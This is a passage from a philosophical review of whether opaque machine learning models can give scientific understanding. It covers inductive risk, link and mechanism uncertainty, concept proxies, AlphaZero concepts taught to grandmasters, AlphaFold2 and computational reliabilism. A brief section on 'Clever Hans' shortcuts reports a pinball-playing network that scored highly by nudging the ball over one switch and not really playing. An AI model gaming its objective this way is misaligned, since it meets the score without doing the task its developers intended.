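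Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* gives explainability a larger role. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Some philosophers argue people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Sullivan applies this argument to opacity, which she divides into an external problem and an internal one.

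The external problem is whether a model's data and the dependencies it has found are true of the target. For instance, a study of racial bias in American police stops used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that having someone else judge race from the driving licence photo might reduce errors. If such errors hid real bias, governments might fail to act on it.

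The internal problem is whether the dependencies people extract from a model match how the model works. Saliency maps suggested that the face network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyles. A claim that it recognised sexual orientation from face shape would therefore have been largely wrong about the network, whatever the truth about hormones.

Sullivan wants stronger evidence on both points for the face network than for a network that reads handwritten digits. People have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics, so a mistake could do a lot of harm. If the most reliable explanation method needs expensive computing power, researchers should pay for it in such a case. Sullivan now takes a much less relaxed view of opacity than before, allowing that the flaws of current methods could prevent people from understanding a high-stakes phenomenon with an opaque model.

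High stakes are a good reason to be careful about accepting an explanation, but it is harder to see why they should affect whether someone understands. If a botanist and an oncologist had equally good evidence for equally accurate explanations, it would be strange if only the botanist understood, just because mistakes in botany usually do less harm.

Sullivan's best case also has a problem. She suggests that a saliency map for the melanoma network could support a claim such as "without these visual patterns, this mole would not have been a melanoma". This may be true of the network's classification. But changing a tumour's appearance would not cure the patient, so the claim is true of the disease only if it means that moles without the patterns are less likely to be cancerous. The medical evidence linking appearance to melanoma supports that association but does not show that the appearance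 explains the cancer.

### Why predictions alone do not explain

Beisbart later examined when a network's prediction can give someone explanatory understanding. A meteorologist might know how to train a weather network and what its inputs and outputs mean, but nothing about what happens in between. If the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, does the meteorologist understand why the storm occurs?

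They would first need an explanation, and the only candidate the network offers is roughly this argument, where *h* is the function it computes:

1. Today's weather is as the input describes it.
2. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way that *h* specifies.
3. Therefore, tomorrow's weather will be as the output describes it.

The second premise may conceal a law, a cause or a mechanism, but the meteorologist, unlike the author of a simulation, can't tell whether it does. Some philosophers would accept unifying the storm with other phenomena as a form of explanation, but the argument doesn't do this either, because there is no reason to think the network can predict anything except weather. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn 2026) argues that networks usually fit even a single domain with disconnected local solutions. Finally, the output is a long list of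 numbers, many of which have nothing to do with the storm.

Beisbart considers a possible exception, the graph network that recovered Newton's law, but calls it a case of "explanation in, explanation out" because its designers built so much of the theory into it.

An explanation also has to be correct, at least in its central respects. Even if the network contains an explanation, that explanation could be a how-possibly one that gives the right forecasts without describing what happens in the atmosphere.

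Next, the meteorologist has to accept the explanation, which is difficult if they have never seen it. They could believe that the network contains a correct explanation, just as someone can believe a friend knows the address of a party without knowing it themselves. Beisbart regards this as a weakened form of acceptance, and it doesn't give the meteorologist an explanation they can use.

The meteorologist must also be able to reason with the explanation. After seeing thousands of forecasts, they may develop a good sense of which conditions lead the network to predict a storm. Beisbart would count this as a degree of objectual understanding, since it isn't based on an explanation. They could also change the input and run the network again to see what it predicts. But then the person and the computer are making the inference together, and Beisbart's question was whether the person understands.

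Finally, they need a justification for accepting the explanation. A network's good record would support the claim that it contains the right explanation if its success would be very surprising otherwise. Beisbart thinks this inference might be reasonable for a network that succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases, but that most present networks have such a narrow range that they could do well with correlations alone.

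The problem therefore starts with the first condition, and the others are hard to meet without it. Beisbart concludes that opacity is the central obstacle, though not in Humphreys's sense, since people often know which laws a simulation contains even when they can't follow its calculations. The meteorologist lacks a description of what the network does in terms of the weather. Strong evidence that the network tracks correlations in the atmosphere would reduce link uncertainty but would not supply this description.

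Beisbart is more optimistic about scientists who do more than read off a prediction. Knüsel and Baumberger studied global warming with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They ran it with and without the effect of human activity on the Earth's energy balance, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included that effect. This suggests that human activity is at least a partial cause.

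This inference could fail if the model left out another cause that changed at the same time, and ruling that out requires considerable knowledge of the climate. But Knüsel and Baumberger did not need to know how the trees worked, as Beisbart acknowledges. The case is quite a good example for Sullivan because they mostly needed to know about the target.

### When a simulation supplies the understanding

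*Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (Meskhidze 2021) describes another case in which opacity does little harm. Cosmologists simulate how gravity gathers matter into clusters, using different values for a few basic properties of the universe, such as how much matter it contains. They compare the results with observations to find out which values are probably right. A single simulation can involve more than 16 million particles, and cosmologists need results for too many combinations of values to simulate them all.

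They therefore simulate some of the combinations and train a model, called an emulator, to fill in the rest. The Cosmic Emulator needed only 37 simulations to cover five properties. When its developers tested it on ten further combinations, it was accurate to within 1%. It uses a statistical method for drawing smooth curves through known points. Another emulator, PkANN, uses a neural network. It covers a wider range of values but needs at least ten times as many simulations. If *s* is the simulation, the chain from the target to the learned model has an extra step:

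*f* ← *s* ← *h*

The emulators contain no physical laws. Meskhidze argues that they can still provide understanding because cosmologists know the relevant physics and have chosen to ignore it for the moment. She calls this "the method of ignoration", a term from the nineteenth-century physicists William Thomson and Peter Tait.

How much an emulator can explain depends on the question. If cosmologists ask why matter in our universe has its particular distribution, part of the answer is the parameter values that led to it, and an emulator can help find these as well as the simulations can. If they ask why matter forms clusters under so many different parameter values, they need the simulations, in which gravity makes small differences in density grow.

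Meskhidze also claims that the emulators are transparent in all three of Creel's senses. This seems too generous for PkANN, since someone can know that a program is a neural network without knowing what algorithm it has learned. But a cosmologist who doubts one of its outputs can check it by running a simulation. Sullivan's comparison with factorials works best here, because people know what function the network is supposed to compute and have another way to compute it.

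Meskhidze doesn't extend this conclusion to every learned model. She thinks scientists may be right to worry if they use a network to answer causal questions and have no simulation behind it. The deep patient network is in that position. In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, Meskhidze (2024) discusses teaching physical laws to learning algorithms as a way to deal with their opacity, but nobody has comparable laws for schizophrenia.

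### Not knowing the mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the problem. A learned model identifies informational dependencies, meaning that some things carry information about others. Scientists don't know which causal mechanisms produce these dependencies, and Jensen calls this lack of knowledge "mechanism uncertainty". She also thinks Sullivan's comparison of learned models with simplified models such as Schelling's exaggerates how much learned models help to explain their targets.

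Jensen suggests comparing learned models with phenomenological models instead, which describe from observations how a target behaves, but not why. Balmer's formula is a good example, because there was little doubt that it was linked to hydrogen and only the mechanism was missing. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also make this comparison, and argue that people build learned models mostly without relying on the theory of the field in which they use them.

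The table separates three things that can go wrong independently.

| Model | Can people follow how it works? | Does it match data on its target? | Do people know the mechanism in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's checkerboard | Yes | It produces segregation, but does not predict particular cities | It proposes one, with limited evidence |
| Balmer's formula before 1913 | Yes | Yes | No |
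| Deep patient network, for schizophrenia | No | Yes | No |
| PkANN | Not the trained network | Yes, through the simulations | Yes, gravity |

Sullivan could reply that mechanism uncertainty is a kind of link uncertainty, since her definition of a link includes evidence that the causes or dependencies in a model also operate in the target. To that extent, the dispute is about how to use the word "link".

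But Schelling proposed a mechanism, so sociologists could investigate whether people move for the reasons he suggested. The deep patient network comes with no proposal about what causes schizophrenia, so researchers have to think of a mechanism before they can look for evidence of one. Jensen's term makes this difference clearer than Sullivan's does.

### Facts, words and the value of explainability

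Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Nobody in this debate thinks the deep patient network explains why people develop schizophrenia. Sullivan says it provides understanding of possibilities, while Beisbart would say it adds to objectual understanding. With the melanoma network, Sullivan is largely interested in why a doctor should examine a particular mole more closely. The network would not help if Beisbart asked why the patient had cancer, so both could be right. Most of the debate concerns explanatory understanding, but *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding Applied to the Case of AI* (Stuart, 2025) proposes a pragmatic kind instead, and a network that fails Beisbart's conditions might do better by a different standard.

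They also disagree about the factual question of whether people can establish a link without examining the model. Sometimes people can. The deep patient network's failure on diabetes was visible in its predictions, and Knüsel and Baumberger learned about global warming by changing the inputs to their model. In other cases, people needed to know what a model relied on. Researchers used saliency maps to find the make-up in the dating photographs and the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, and a readable model revealed the problem with asthma. No general rule seems to cover all these cases.

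The dispute affects how researchers should spend their time and money. If Sullivan's original view is right, a team with a rough idea of what its network relies on should usually work on clinical trials or long-term studies of patients rather than better explanations. On her later view, better explanations are worth pursuing when mistakes would be harmful. Räz and Beisbart would also put more work into finding out why networks succeed on new data.

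Beisbart's conditions suggest that a useful explanation method would have to identify something in the network that corresponds to a law, a cause or a mechanism in the target, and show that the network uses it to make its predictions. An accurate description of every neuron might not do this. If Jensen is right, even with a perfect account of the dependencies a network has found, researchers would still have to discover the mechanism in some other way.

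Sullivan's original argument seems to need explainability more than she admits when she says the deep patient network can point researchers to correlations worth investigating. By itself, the network only gives a patient's risk of a disease. If it predicts that someone is likely to develop schizophrenia, researchers can't tell from this whether to look at the person's sleep, their medication or an old infection. They need to find out which parts of the record made the difference to the prediction before they have a correlation to investigate.

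## Discoveries from models whose features have no human name

The entries in a patient's record already have names, so if an explanation method traces a prediction of schizophrenia to a medication or an old infection, researchers know what to look up. Networks that learn from images or detector readings, however, often combine their inputs into features of their own, and scientists may have no concept for some of these. Boge argues that deep learning could therefore produce discoveries that nobody can explain.

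An explanation method could still point to such a feature by marking the readings that mattered or identifying the units that respond to them. But someone would have to recognise what the marked readings have in common, and people mostly do this with concepts they already have.

### Finding something without knowing what it is

Many discoveries made with neural networks don't raise this problem. Astrophysicists used a network called SPINN to find four new pulsars. They knew what a pulsar is, so they could check the candidates with further observations and explain them with existing theory.

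Boge thinks scientists need three steps to get from a network's success to an understanding of the target. They decide what the inputs and outputs mean, work out what the trained network represents, and then use background knowledge to connect that representation to mechanisms. Labels help a great deal. For example, physicists who train a network to separate collisions involving a heavy Higgs boson from ordinary ones already have a theory of that boson.

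Unsupervised networks learn without labels. An autoencoder, for example, is trained to compress each data point into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary collisions should rebuild unusual ones badly, so physicists can use it to look for events that no theory predicted. In a benchmark test by Farina and colleagues, this worked even when the training data contained some of the unusual events, as long as there weren't too many. But physicists would learn from a real search only that certain collisions are strange.

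According to Boge, scientists are especially likely to make a discovery they can't explain when they are exploring with little theory, the network is unsupervised, the finding is unexpected, and understanding it requires a radically new concept. Particle physicists may soon be in this position, since experiments have ruled out many of the favoured extensions of the Standard Model.

Scientists made discoveries they could not yet explain long before there were neural networks. When physicists found the muon, Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?", and Michael Faraday took about two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force. A discovery from a model whose features have no human name would be new in that nobody could write down the regularity, as Balmer could for hydrogen's spectral lines.

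King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces attempts to make computers form concepts back to Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO in the 1970s and 1980s. King considers it an unsolved problem to build a machine that invents concepts its designers didn't specify. Boge thinks deep networks already do something similar, though they can't output a description of what they have formed.

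### Proxies for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) does not claim that networks have concepts. Boge uses a modest account, on which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable mental representation that its owner can combine with others. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may have concepts in this sense.

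A functional concept proxy does the work of a concept in some tasks but not in all. Let *x* be something in a network, *y* a concept and *T* a set of tasks, and let *R*(*x*, *y*, *t*) mean that *x* plays all the causal roles in task *t* that *y* would play in a thinker. Then *x* is a proxy for *y* relative to *T* if:

$$\forall t\in T\;\,R(x,y,t)\;\;\wedge\;\;\exists t'\notin T\;\,\neg R(x,y,t')$$

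A regression formula with a term for social class presumably also contains a proxy by this definition, but only because somebody put it there. Boge considers deep networks special because they develop proxies themselves.

Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures and found units whose activity matched the trees in them. The more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. Within this task, the units served the same function as a painter's concept of a tree. Other units produced meaningless vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. Boge infers that the network had connected beds with smudges, which a person who knows what a bed is would hardly do, and that it had learned only which pixels go together.

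The smudges are weak evidence of this, because Bau and colleagues removed them by switching off the units responsible. A network could have the concept of a bed and still produce smudges when it draws one. But Boge's argument about science doesn't depend on the difference between concepts and proxies, since a network with real concepts could also exceed human understanding.

Boge thinks proxies make the problem worse, because a system with real concepts could probably explain its findings, while one without them might offer only nonsense. Boge had in mind language models from 2022, and models have since become much better at this kind of task. GPT-6 Astra gave highly faithful descriptions of Liu and Yang's stroke models, but it could describe them in terms of familiar medical variables.

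The pendulum experiment by Iten and colleagues shows that interpreting a network's features depends heavily on already having terms for them. They trained a network called SciNet to predict the position of a simulated pendulum, and allowed it only three units to encode the pendulum's past motion. After training, one unit's activity tracked the damping constant in the oscillator equation, another's tracked the spring constant, and the third was hardly active. Nobody had given SciNet these quantities, but the researchers recognised them by plotting the units' activity against constants they already knew. Without the equation, they would have had two numbers that varied between pendulums and no idea what to compare them with.

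Iten and colleagues hope that such networks will eventually suggest new formulations of quantum mechanics. Boge doubts that the necessary concepts would be easy to extract from them, given how hard physicists had to work to reach the current ones.

### Clever Hans and actually smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but investigation showed that it was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers use its name for networks that succeed through an irrelevant cue, as the COVID-19 networks did with the markers on X-rays. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network that scored better than people at a pinball video game hardly played pinball. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. On a real machine, that much nudging would soon have ended the game.

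In what Boge calls the "actually smart Hans" problem, the network has found a feature that holds throughout the target system, but people have no concept for it. One could imagine a horse that can add living among people who have no numbers. They might notice that its taps predict how long their grain will last, and even see which sacks it looks at, without understanding what it is doing.

An expert may find it hard to tell the two problems apart, because in both the explanation highlights something that seems meaningless. For example, when researchers altered a picture of a panda with noise too faint for people to notice, an image network classified it as a gibbon, more confidently than it had classified the original as a panda. Although this looks like Clever Hans behaviour, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable to such noise because they rely on features that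 work well on new images, even though tiny changes can destroy them. An expert who dismisses every unfamiliar feature as a shortcut could therefore reject a real discovery. Testing the network under new conditions won't always settle the matter, since a shortcut like the patients' posture in Oh and Jin's example would pass.

Boge thinks scientists will probably face this problem but doesn't claim that they must. The argument would be stronger with a real case. In Boge's examples from physics, researchers could identify the features the network used because they already had the concepts of mass, angle and damping.

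### When a model only supplies the idea

Duede thinks philosophers have become too pessimistic about opacity because they focus on cases where scientists treat a network's output as a finding. Scientists often use the output only to decide what to investigate. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with hypotheses, and the context of justification, where they show that a hypothesis is correct. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream and confirms it in the laboratory, nobody needs to know how the dream came about.

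Duede's clearest case comes from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with invariants, numbers that don't change when someone deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, so the two kinds were probably connected.

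They then used gradients to see which inputs mattered, and three stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, called the meridional translation, and the longitudinal translation λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope of a knot *K*:

$$\text{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

Their first conjecture about the slope and the signature failed for some specially constructed knots. They revised it and proved the new version.

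The network supplied evidence that a connection existed and a short list of quantities to look at. The proof doesn't mention the network, so the network's opacity is no reason to doubt the theorem. Duede adds that even the gradients only saved time, since the mathematicians could have tried different combinations of inputs instead. This seems right, but the case doesn't raise the hardest part of Boge's problem, because the network's inputs were quantities that mathematicians had already defined and could use to build the new concept.

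Duede's other case is about earthquake aftershocks. Seismologists can predict fairly well how strong aftershocks will be and how quickly they will die down, but not where they will occur. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network to predict the locations. A common score for such forecasts is the AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a random place with an aftershock above a random place without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The usual criterion, based on stress changes in the rock, scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85.

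The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities. Three quantities that seismologists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede concludes that an opaque network led to a better theory whose justification doesn't depend on the network.

This case has held up less well. Synced (2019) reports that the data scientist Rajiv Shah criticised the study's methods, and that its authors replied by questioning his knowledge of earthquakes. Mignan and Broccardo (2019) then published a critique, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, in *Nature*, where the original study had appeared. They obtained similar results with a single neuron, whereas the original network had 13,451 parameters. Similarly, in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake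 Counts* (2026), a neural network at first forecast weekly earthquake counts better than a linear model, but the advantage disappeared once the linear model could give each area its own base rate.

The three physical quantities may be good predictors whatever one thinks of the network, as Duede could reply, but their agreement with the network's forecasts supports them only to the extent that the network is right about earthquakes. An independent justification has to come from records of real aftershocks. The critique also gives anyone who suspects an actually smart Hans a reason to try a simple model before looking for a new concept. If one neuron does as well as a deep network, the deep network has probably not found anything very mysterious.

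Duede and Boge disagree less than it may seem. Duede is right that a hypothesis can be justified however opaque its source, but Boge's concern is that people may not get from the network to a hypothesis at all. Opacity can also add work before a hypothesis is justified. Most of the surprising relationships that GPT-6 Astra extracted from the stroke models did not hold up in later patients. These failures did not undermine the relationships that held up, but someone had to test every relationship to tell which were which.

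### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a good place to look for unnamed features because people have studied it for centuries and computers now play it much better than people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human concepts in its network.

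Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, but low accuracy in detecting human concepts doesn't show what those layers represent instead.

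Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such concepts and teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered worse. They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the space of the network's activations *z*, and required it to be at least as strong in the preferred line (+) as in the worse ones (−):

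$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every step }t$$

For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They looked for a direction that met these conditions and had few non-zero entries, so that it would contain little that was irrelevant.

Most of these directions were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
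- **Is it new?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between grandmasters. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The novelty test is indirect. A concept could pass it because grandmasters rarely use an idea, even if they know it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in the experiment. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

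| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, since changes this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. The average gain would still be more than twice 0.3.

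The grandmasters had no comparison group, so it is hard to say what they learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts, or they may simply have started to look for stranger moves after seeing several of AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and call the result a proof of concept. They did run a comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones.

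One of the puzzles illustrates what was new. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the position of Black's king, which later let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them this way in such a position. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and described one of AlphaZero's ideas as useful but "not natural".

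This is probably the best evidence so far that people can learn from features without names. The researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for a concept had in common, yet examples seem to have been enough for the grandmasters to make some progress. But the grandmasters gained a skill rather than an explanation of why the moves work, and by Beisbart's conditions that would count as objectual understanding at most. Examples may also work unusually well in chess, where an expert can look at a position and see what each piece is doing. A biologist who studied a dozen protein sequences would be much less likely to notice a pattern in them.

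### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which often determines what the protein does. The network AlphaFold2 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. In a 2020 assessment that compared predictions with experimentally determined shapes, it was accurate to within experimental error for about two thirds of the proteins. Boge notes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that researchers had determined some 300,000 structures by experiment, while AlphaFold2 has predicted more than 200 million.

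AlphaFold2's designers built in a good deal of knowledge about how proteins evolved, the physical forces on molecules, and geometry. The model predicted the shapes of proteins but gave no account of why a protein folds as it does. A staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit had made the same point about the original AlphaFold in January 2020, writing that it "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure".

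Senior and colleagues, who made the original AlphaFold, had tried to learn about folding from their network, which predicted the distances between amino acids. They used integrated gradients to find which inputs affected a prediction. For two amino acids in direct contact, the most important inputs were pairs of amino acids within or between the local structures containing those two. These structures include coils called helices, which biologists had known about for decades. Biologists also knew the proteins' true shapes from experiments, so they could easily recognise what the network was using.

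Experiments have confirmed many of the predicted shapes, but they provide much less support for the explanation as an account of folding. The scores suggest that the network uses local structure to predict distances in the finished protein, but they don't show how the chain reaches that shape.

### Three paths from a model to understanding

Boge describes three ways in which scientists might get from a successful model to an understanding of the target.

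**Scientists can learn the model's method.** An explanation of how the model reaches its predictions may show them a new way to approach the subject. The grandmasters did something similar when they studied AlphaZero's plans. An explanation may also show that the model relies on a feature scientists had never thought relevant.

**Scientists can build an explanatory model that makes the same predictions as the opaque one.** Explanation methods help identify the variables, and scientists then construct a theory from them. Faucett and colleagues do this in particle physics by comparing a network's decisions with quantities that physicists already use, and Wetzel uses symbolic regression to turn what a network has learned into a readable formula. The aftershock study used the same approach.

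Scientists can use the model directly. A biologist can learn a protein's shape from AlphaFold2 without explaining the network. Boge expects this to provide much weaker understanding than a good explanation would, and mostly of the objectual kind, but it can contribute to research that later leads to an explanation.

Researchers have so far used well-understood benchmark data when trying to build an explanatory model to match a network, and Boge cautions that the task may be much harder with data that nobody understands. With SciNet's pendulum and the simulated bosons, too, people knew the answer before they looked inside the network. The knot theorem and AlphaZero's plans are better evidence because they were new to experts. However, mathematicians could prove the theorem and chess players could follow AlphaZero's plans move by move, whereas physicists with an unexplained set of collisions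 might not know what to measure next.

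## Relying on an opaque model without explaining it

A biologist who gets a protein's shape from AlphaFold2 mainly needs the shape to be right. Some philosophers think scientists can rely on opaque models much as doctors relied on aspirin, which they prescribed long before anyone understood how it works. On this view, people need evidence that a model is reliable, and an explanation of the model is at most one source of that evidence.

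### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed the best-known version of this view for computer simulations. It starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

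Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a proposition about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to give trustworthy results. The person doesn't have to follow the simulation's calculations. This is meant to get around Humphreys's problem that no human could check every step.

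Goldman doesn't require people to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to give reasons, and they describe four sources of them:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether different models give the same result. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though one had 5–10% more of the population falling ill.
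- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers know from experience which techniques tend to work.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, but think that fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce, have to rely on it more. They also require the sources themselves to be reliable, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

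Researchers have fewer grounds for relying on learned models. Programmers can check the code that trains a network, but there are usually no equations that the trained network is supposed to solve, and experts choose few of its assumptions. Researchers must therefore rely mostly on validation, which requires confirmed outcomes. If they know little about the target and have few confirmed outcomes, they may have no good way to establish that a network is reliable.

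Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that its doses are right. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools would add much, because such a tool may be as opaque as the program it explains, and a doctor who trusts its heat map would then still be relying on an opaque program. But a reliabilist could trust an opaque explanation tool that had done well in tests of faithfulness, for the same reason that they could trust an opaque dose calculator.

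### Why accuracy is not enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence for reliability into three types: technical performance, use of scientific knowledge and expertise, and scrutiny by the scientific community. Good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient.

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016, on more than 1,850 ID photographs, to distinguish people with no criminal convictions from people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. It achieved an AUC of 0.954, and a version trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán argues that the network's output doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what researchers know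 about crime or to the laws that define it.

That verdict seems right, but people can reach it only because they know a lot about crime. Durán has a different answer for models that contain no such knowledge. The BenevolentAI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19 by searching known links between genes, diseases and drugs. If a system had suggested the same drug by analysing data alone, Durán says, researchers should not have believed the suggestion until they had related it to what they knew about COVID-19 and run clinical trials. But by then the trials would provide most of the justification. For a poorly understood disease, the theory may therefore amount to advice to test each suggestion separately.

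Durán also thinks that looking inside Wu and Zhang's network would not justify its outputs, because justifying them with the functions that produced them would be circular. But an explanation can give people a reason to distrust a network, as the saliency maps did when they highlighted make-up and hairstyles in the dating photographs.

### When conditions change

A model that is reliable in one place or period may not be reliable in another. If *c* stands for the conditions under which people use a model, its overall reliability is:

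$$R=\sum_c P(c)\;P(\text{correct}\mid c)$$

Either factor can change. People may start using the model under conditions that were rare or absent during testing, or it may become less accurate under conditions that look the same as before.

In 2018, Rasp and colleagues trained a network to replace the part of a climate model that represents clouds. It was very accurate in tests, but *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) reports that it failed in unfamiliar conditions, when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 °C. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it failed because it doesn't represent the physical processes. AlphaFold2 has less trouble of this kind, partly because biologists already had examples of nearly all the shapes that single protein domains take, whereas climate scientists are unlikely to have such complete examples of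 a future climate.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of the second kind. A toxic factory causes severe cancers in the surrounding area, so when a scan is unclear, an algorithm correctly assumes the worst for patients from that postcode. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm still makes the same assumption. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. They can't tell from their patients that the operations were unnecessary, because nobody sees what would have happened without surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, could reveal the mistake.

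This objection is serious because acting on a prediction can remove the outcome needed to check it. An explanation showing that the algorithm relied on the postcode might have warned the hospital, but only if someone there knew about the factory.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer their critics by stressing that their list of indicators is open and has no fixed ranking. Trust comes in degrees, and people can add indicators, such as a measure of the uncertainty of each prediction and, presumably, randomised trials. This makes the theory flexible, but leaves much of the choosing and weighing of indicators to whoever applies it. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle how the indicators fit together or for what range of cases a model is reliable. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado demand more from the start. They want trust in simulations to rest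 on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, and the last requirement would be hard for many networks to meet.

Véliz and colleagues also found an inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say their theory doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In their response, they again present the theory as an alternative that doesn't require opening the algorithm. The most sensible reading is probably that an explanation is one useful indicator among many, and people can sometimes do without it.

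### Imaging black holes

Astronomers can't visit a black hole or experiment on one, so Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, regard imaging one as a hard test of whether people can trust opaque methods. They examine the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together have about the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. Because the gaps between the telescopes are large, many different images fit the data. Imaging algorithms choose among them using general assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. The telescope's collaboration has published images of M87\*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, and Sagittarius A\*, the one at the centre of our own.

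The analysis is slow. The first image of M87\* appeared in 2019 but used data from 2017, and the images published in 2024 and 2025 used data from 2018 and 2021. The telescopes observe for about a week a year, and an expanded array could observe for months, so astronomers are looking for faster methods. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque one:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
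2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. The method's results agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

The first three conditions are enough in familiar domains, such as monitoring M87\* at a resolution astronomers have already achieved. In a new domain, such as imaging at higher resolution, researchers cannot meet the third and need the fourth.

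A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive shows how scientists can rely on an opaque model without explaining it. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on their classifications found 2,487 more. Astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. The network was not especially reliable by itself, but it didn't need to be, because experts checked what it found.

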